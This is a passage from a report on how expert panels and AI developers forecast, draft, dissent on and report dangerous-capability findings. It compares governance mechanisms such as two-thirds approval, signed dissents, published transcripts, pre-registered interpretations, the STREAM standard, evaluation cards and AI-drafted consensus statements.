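In the laboratory trial, forecasters made the opposite error. They expected AI to raise the novices' success rate from 12% to 27%, but the actual rates were 6.6% without AI and 5.2% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting a median of 40% for novices with AI, while superforecasters predicted 16%. The forecasters were judging models that already existed, so asking experts what a model can do now cannot replace testing it. Together with the virology result, this suggests that specialists underestimated how soon AI would do well on written tests and overestimated how much that would help a beginner in the laboratory.

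Elicitation can also record what experts think would follow from a result before they know the result. In the biological risk study, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. AI had already done so by the time the institute published the study. But when Parry and colleagues later asked a different group about a similar, slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median was again 0.3%. The later group may have had more faith in safeguards or attached less importance to the virology test. Either way, the first group's conditional forecast did not predict the later group's estimate once the condition had been met.

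After learning the trial's results and seeing one another's forecasts, the later group lowered its median to 0.2%, and its answers moved closer together. Its members may have learned something or conformed, but nobody can separate the two explanations because they received both kinds of information at once.

Forecasters can also misjudge what companies will disclose. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports an online survey of 421 people, mostly AI professionals early in their careers. Their year-ahead predictions were nearly exact for some test scores. But they predicted that AI would reach 62% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, partly because many expected companies to avoid reporting alarming scores. It reached 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to "High",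 which it did. That rating was OpenAI's decision, and a company can choose a high rating as a precaution. Forecasters who doubted that AI could help novices may therefore have been partly right about its usefulness to novices in the laboratory, even if they were wrong about the rating.

All these people gave individual numbers, and many were still badly wrong, so structured elicitation does not prevent a shared mistake, but it does make the mistake measurable. Most of the biologists gave dates after 2030, so after the result in April 2025, readers could see that those forecasts were at least five years too late and could treat the biologists' other dates with more suspicion. If the biologists had instead jointly written that AI "may eventually rival specialists", the same result would have seemed to confirm their view.

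## Changing the rules for drafting, dissent and approval

Separate estimates reach readers only if the people who approve the text keep them in. Several proposals would change who can alter or hold back a sentence, what dissenters can publish, and when a group has to commit to a position. Organisations have tried some of these changes, but researchers have seldom measured whether the changes made findings clearer or more accurate.

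### Two-thirds approval with dissenting footnotes

In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) suggested a way to involve governments in the panel's work without giving each one a veto. Governments were still negotiating the panel at the time. Under the plan, 15 to 20 independent experts write an annual report and a council of 40 governments reviews it. The experts' wording stands unless two thirds of the council, or 27 governments, vote to change it. Any government can record its dissent in a footnote. The council then approves the whole report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds vote.

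The main difference from the IPCC is that the Oxford plan keeps a disputed sentence unless a large majority of governments wants it changed. At the IPCC, one government's objection can be enough to get a sentence changed or removed. Suppose each of the 40 governments independently has a 10% chance of wanting a particular warning softened. At least one will want this about 99% of the time, but a majority of 27 almost never will. Governments often vote in blocs, so the plan would protect warnings less than this example suggests.

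Fourteen governments could not change the report's wording, but they could still refuse to approve it as a whole, and they could use that threat to get the experts to soften a sentence before the vote. The plan removes the governments' vetoes, but the experts would keep theirs because they would have to agree on the annual report by consensus. Morse and colleagues try to reduce this problem by asking the experts to include every credible position.

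Footnotes could also make the science look more disputed than it is, for example if ten governments attach the same objection to a well-supported warning. Governments rarely use their right to record dissent at the IPCC, but they might dissent more often on AI.

The UN chose a different design, in which governments do not approve the text, so nobody has measured the effect of the Oxford rule. One of the smaller ideas in the Oxford proposal would be easy to copy. Specialist working groups would publish their reports as preliminary drafts once two thirds of their members approved, before the main committee had commented. Readers would get the findings sooner and could later compare the draft with the final version.

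### Dissents with names on them

A dissenting expert can explain an objection at more length in a signed appendix than in a footnote. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the 1986 Challenger space shuttle accident, added one to its report. He pointed out that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among managers.

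NASA flew 110 more shuttle missions and lost one of them, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of losing at least one was about 67% by the engineers' estimate and about 0.1% by the managers'. The appendix therefore gave readers a much better idea of the danger than the managers' figure did. But people remember the dissents that turned out to be right, so one famous case can't show how often dissenters are correct.

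Few people volunteer to dissent in public. Members of the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee vote publicly under their own names. *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) cites earlier research showing that, under chairman Alan Greenspan, members disagreed much more in discussion than their official votes suggested. The American medical panels that almost never published minority reports may have had the same problem. A group could avoid it by asking every member for a figure and a reason, so that nobody has to volunteer to dissent.

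Outside testers can also sign their own findings. SecureBio has published some of its assessments independently of the developers. In April 2026 it had a week to test two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and reported that the model beat every human expert score on its tests of biological knowledge. It called the results on longer practical tasks strong but less conclusive. Readers can compare both findings with OpenAI's own system card, which they couldn't do if the company had merged them into one agreed conclusion.

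### Open transcripts at the Federal Reserve

Publishing drafts and comments would let outsiders see who asked for a weaker sentence, but it might also stop people from speaking frankly. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Reserve. Staff taped the rate committee's meetings to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then destroyed the tapes. In 1993, under pressure from Congress, the Fed agreed to release transcripts. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought nobody would ever read their words with what they said once they knew the public would.

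*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) makes this comparison for 1989 to 1997. After 1993, members were less likely to voice disagreement with Greenspan's proposed interest rate. Their votes had been public all along and did not change, which suggests that publicity, not the state of the economy, made them more guarded. Members also read more prepared statements and interrupted one another less.

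A committee can disagree less without making worse decisions. Iaryczower and colleagues statistically modelled how the committee's members formed and voiced their opinions from 1970 to 2008. They too find that transparency reduced dissent on average, but they estimate that it made members more likely to recommend the right policy. Members who usually favoured high or low rates seem to have held back these leanings to look competent and unbiased.

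The estimated improvement was uneven, with members doing better under transparency in recessions and worse in booms. Transparency therefore led to fewer missed warnings and more false alarms if a recession is the danger, and the reverse if inflation is. The improvement is less certain than the fall in disagreement, because the researchers had to infer from their model which policy was right.

To let outsiders see where findings were softened, a panel could publish dated drafts, the written comments on them and the name of whoever requested each change. It could keep its conversations private, since verbatim transcripts would reveal far more than outsiders need for this purpose. The IPCC already publishes much of this material after each report, but it is unclear whether that has made its authors bolder or more timid.

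People who want to hide an objection can make it by telephone, and authors can soften a finding before they write the first draft. Company lawyers might also worry that a plaintiff would use the drafts in court, and tell staff to write less down. Giving the drafts to an independent auditor, or publishing them a year later, would reduce that worry, but readers would then learn of any softening too late to act on it.

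### Deciding beforehand what a result would mean

Testers can write down what they would conclude from each possible result before they see any. In an invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a company registers in advance how it will interpret a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert skill. A higher score would be only weak evidence that the model has it, and would call for more tests. The company treats the two outcomes differently because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping someone in a laboratory.

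Deciding in advance how to score a test matters most when a model is close to a threshold. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at the threshold, and there are five equally reasonable ways to score the test. If each has an independent 50% chance of putting the model below the threshold, there is a 97% chance that at least one will. A company that chooses its scoring method after seeing the results can therefore almost always find one that puts the model below the threshold, and a critic can just as easily find one that puts it above.

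Developers sometimes change their methods between models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic switched between averaging 5 and 10 runs of a science test. On a mathematics contest, OpenAI used the most common answer out of 64 for one model and out of 8 for a later one. These were not tests of dangerous capabilities, and the companies may have had good reasons for the changes, but the examples show that developers have a lot of room to choose their methods.

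A rule fixed in advance can still be bad, like the majority rule that Anthropic applied to its staff survey on AI research ability. Tests also become too easy, and new evidence can make an old threshold look unreasonable. McCaslin and colleagues therefore let developers revise an interpretation as long as they disclose the change.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin and colleagues included advance registration in STREAM, their standard for reporting chemical and biological test results. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups, which cover the threat, the design and grading of the test, how testers got the model to perform, its scores, the human or other scores used for comparison, and how the results are interpreted. Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a fuller one. For each criterion, a report earns half a point for meeting the minimum, a full point for also meeting all or most of the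 fuller requirement, and nothing if it misses the minimum.

The criterion on disagreement, for example, gives a company half a point for disclosing whether staff had any notable disagreement or uncertainty about the results, even if the answer is no. To earn the full point, the company must also summarise the dispute and explain how it dealt with it. Most system cards include no such disclosure, so readers can't tell whether everyone agreed.

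STREAM grades only how tests are reported. A company could describe a useless test perfectly and get full marks, so a high score does not show that a model is safe. The first version also leaves out trials with human participants, which often provide better evidence than written tests.

In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025. For each test, they counted the criteria that the report met at least partly. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The highest count for any test in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 was 11 of 23, and in Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 5 of 19.

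Companies could improve just by copying one another, since 16 of the 23 criteria were partly met by at least one of the three reports. None of the reports met the other seven. No company had published a sample question, fully described how it got the model to perform, or said which results would have changed its conclusion.

Two examples show how an omission can hide a warning. On a virology test, OpenAI reported 59% both for o3 and for its older model o1, which looked like no progress. It had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio used a harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 only 35%. (SecureBio recommended the harder version only after OpenAI's report came out.)

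Reed and colleagues also added the human expert scores that were missing from Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the rest, although the experts took a harder version of one test.

All three researchers had helped write STREAM, and grading a report involves judgement, so an independent group might reach somewhat different scores. All three reports came out before the standard did, so the study provides a baseline, and repeating it on newer reports would show whether reporting has improved. Finding out whether readers of a high-scoring report judge the danger more accurately would require a separate experiment with readers.

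### Evaluation cards

One person has to fill in a STREAM report and another has to grade it. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes software that gathers test results from public databases and adds the same four kinds of information to each. The card shows whether anyone could repeat the test, how well the test is documented, who reported the score, and whether other reports of the same score differ.

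The researchers ran the software on about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the public record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, the scores came from only one party. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. A single reported score may therefore be less reliable than it looks.

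These figures cover AI tests of every kind, and dangerous capability evaluations may be better or worse documented. A gap in a database doesn't prove that the developer failed to record the setting. The cards contain no private estimates or dissents, so they help readers check a score but not the conclusion a company drew from it. *Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) offers a related 27-question form for describing the test itself.

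### A deadline and a default text

A group could also agree that the chair will publish the current text on a set date, along with every unresolved objection. When a text needs consensus, a member who would prefer no warning gains by stalling. With a deadline, the chair's text would be published anyway, so that member has a reason to suggest better wording early.

In the toy calculation about reviewers, repeated objections held up a group of 195 for about 42 weeks. A four-week deadline would prevent that delay, and 98% of first comments would still arrive in time. The group would publish with some disputes unsettled, but readers could see which ones.

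The International AI Safety Report comes closest to this arrangement, since its chair can settle the wording and print objections. But no one has measured how such a deadline affects speed or accuracy. A chair could abuse it by circulating a difficult passage just before time runs out, and a late reviewer might be the only one to notice a serious mistake. The group would also need an exception for details that could help an attacker. A deadline also wouldn't prevent vague findings, because a chair in a hurry could still weaken a claim by adding "may".

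### Letting an AI system write the draft

A neutral drafter might greatly reduce how much a group bargains over words. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system in this role. Members of a small group privately write their opinions on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system treats these predicted rankings as ballots in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winning statement. Members then criticise the statement in private, and the system revises it.

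To compare the system with human drafters, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one person in each to act as mediator. The mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement their group preferred. The 439 participants preferred the AI system's statement 56% of the time and the mediator's 44%. The system's statements were longer, averaging 126 words to the mediators' 105, but participants still agreed with them more after the researchers controlled for length. Separate readers found the system's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The system produced a statement in seconds, while the mediators took several minutes. None of the mediators was a professional, so a skilled human drafter might have done better.

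The participants' preference does not show that the statements were accurate. Most of the questions were about values, so there was no correct answer to compare the statements with. The system also does not check facts, and Tessler and colleagues warn that ill-informed opinions may produce an ill-informed statement.

For risk findings, a system that searches for the sentence with the most support could also quickly settle on a vague one, like the "may" that all five people in the invented bioweapons trial were willing to sign. The readers found the AI's statements clearer, which is some evidence against this worry, but a sentence can be easy to read and still fit estimates of both 35% and 90%.

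The system's voting rule also matters. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* explains that an earlier version tried several rules, including one that considered only the most dissatisfied member. Applied to a warning, that rule would let the most cautious signatory control how strong the text is, much as unanimity does.

Using the system also changed people's minds. In one set of groups, the share whose members all took the same side rose from 23% to 39%. In a second experiment, people who only read one another's opinions did not move closer together. Greater agreement may be welcome in politics, but a panel of experts should record its members' estimates before using such an AI system, so that readers can see how much the members already agreed.

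An AI drafter would be more useful to such a panel if it started from the recorded estimates, and if members checked whether the draft reported their views correctly instead of whether they liked it. Researchers could test this by asking readers to guess the group's median and range from an AI draft and from a human one, then judging the drafts by how accurate the guesses were.

### Rewriting a "cannot rule out"

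Anthropic explained that it had added protections to Claude Opus 4 because "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". The explanation did not include how likely the company thought the danger was, whether its staff agreed, or what would change its mind.

The version below keeps Anthropic's decision but separates these points. None of its figures are Anthropic's, since they come from the invented trial or are made up for illustration.

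- Finding: "In a one-week trial with 120 novices, 45% of those using the model wrote a workable plan for a difficult laboratory procedure, against 15% of those with only the internet. We have not tested laboratory work."
- Probability: "Five testers separately estimated the chance that novices with the model would finish more stages of a laboratory trial than novices without it. The median was 70%."
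- Dissent: "One tester put the chance at 35%, because the written plans omit a step that ruins most first attempts. Another put it at 90%, because the model explains that step when asked."
- Decision: "We are applying ASL-3 protections. We would do so at any probability above 10%."
- Reversal condition: "We will lift the protections if a laboratory trial shows, with 95% confidence, that the model raises novices' success rate by less than 3 percentage points."

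An executive who considers the protections excessive can dispute the 10% figure and has less reason to press the testers to lower their 70%. The testers could sign the first three parts and the executives the last two. If a later card changed the 70% to "some risk", anyone could see which part became vaguer and ask the people who signed it why.

To meet the reversal condition and lift the protections, a company would need a larger trial than the 153-person laboratory one, which was too small to rule out an increase of about 5 points. The company might choose a looser condition to save money, but it would have to do so publicly.

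This format also has drawbacks. A journalist could quote the 70% without the dissent, and a lawyer might object to putting any number in writing. If all five testers have misjudged how useful written plans are in a laboratory, the paragraph will be clear but wrong, although the trial in the last part would eventually reveal the mistake.

The table compares the changes. "Untested" means there is no evidence for that cell, and the likely direction follows where there is good reason to expect one.

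| Change | Clarity | Speed | Missed warnings | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds approval with dissenting footnotes | Untested, probably clearer | Untested, probably faster | Untested, probably fewer | Untested, possibly more |
| Named dissents and signed sections | Clearer in one famous case | Untested | Untested, probably fewer | Untested |
| Verbatim transcripts | Less open disagreement at the Federal Reserve | Untested | Fewer by one estimate, if recession is the danger | More by the same estimate |
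| Published drafts and comments | Changes become traceable, effect on wording untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Rules fixed before results | Untested, probably clearer | Untested | Untested, depends on the rule | Untested, depends on the rule |
| STREAM | Exposed gaps in three reports, effect on later ones untested | Untested | Untested, probably fewer | Untested |
| Evaluation cards | Exposed gaps in public records, effect on later ones untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
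| Deadline with a default text | Untested | Untested, probably faster | Untested, probably fewer | Untested, possibly more |
| AI-drafted statements | Readers found them clearer on political questions | Seconds instead of minutes | Untested | Untested |
| Five-part paragraph | Untested, probably clearer | Untested | Untested | Untested |
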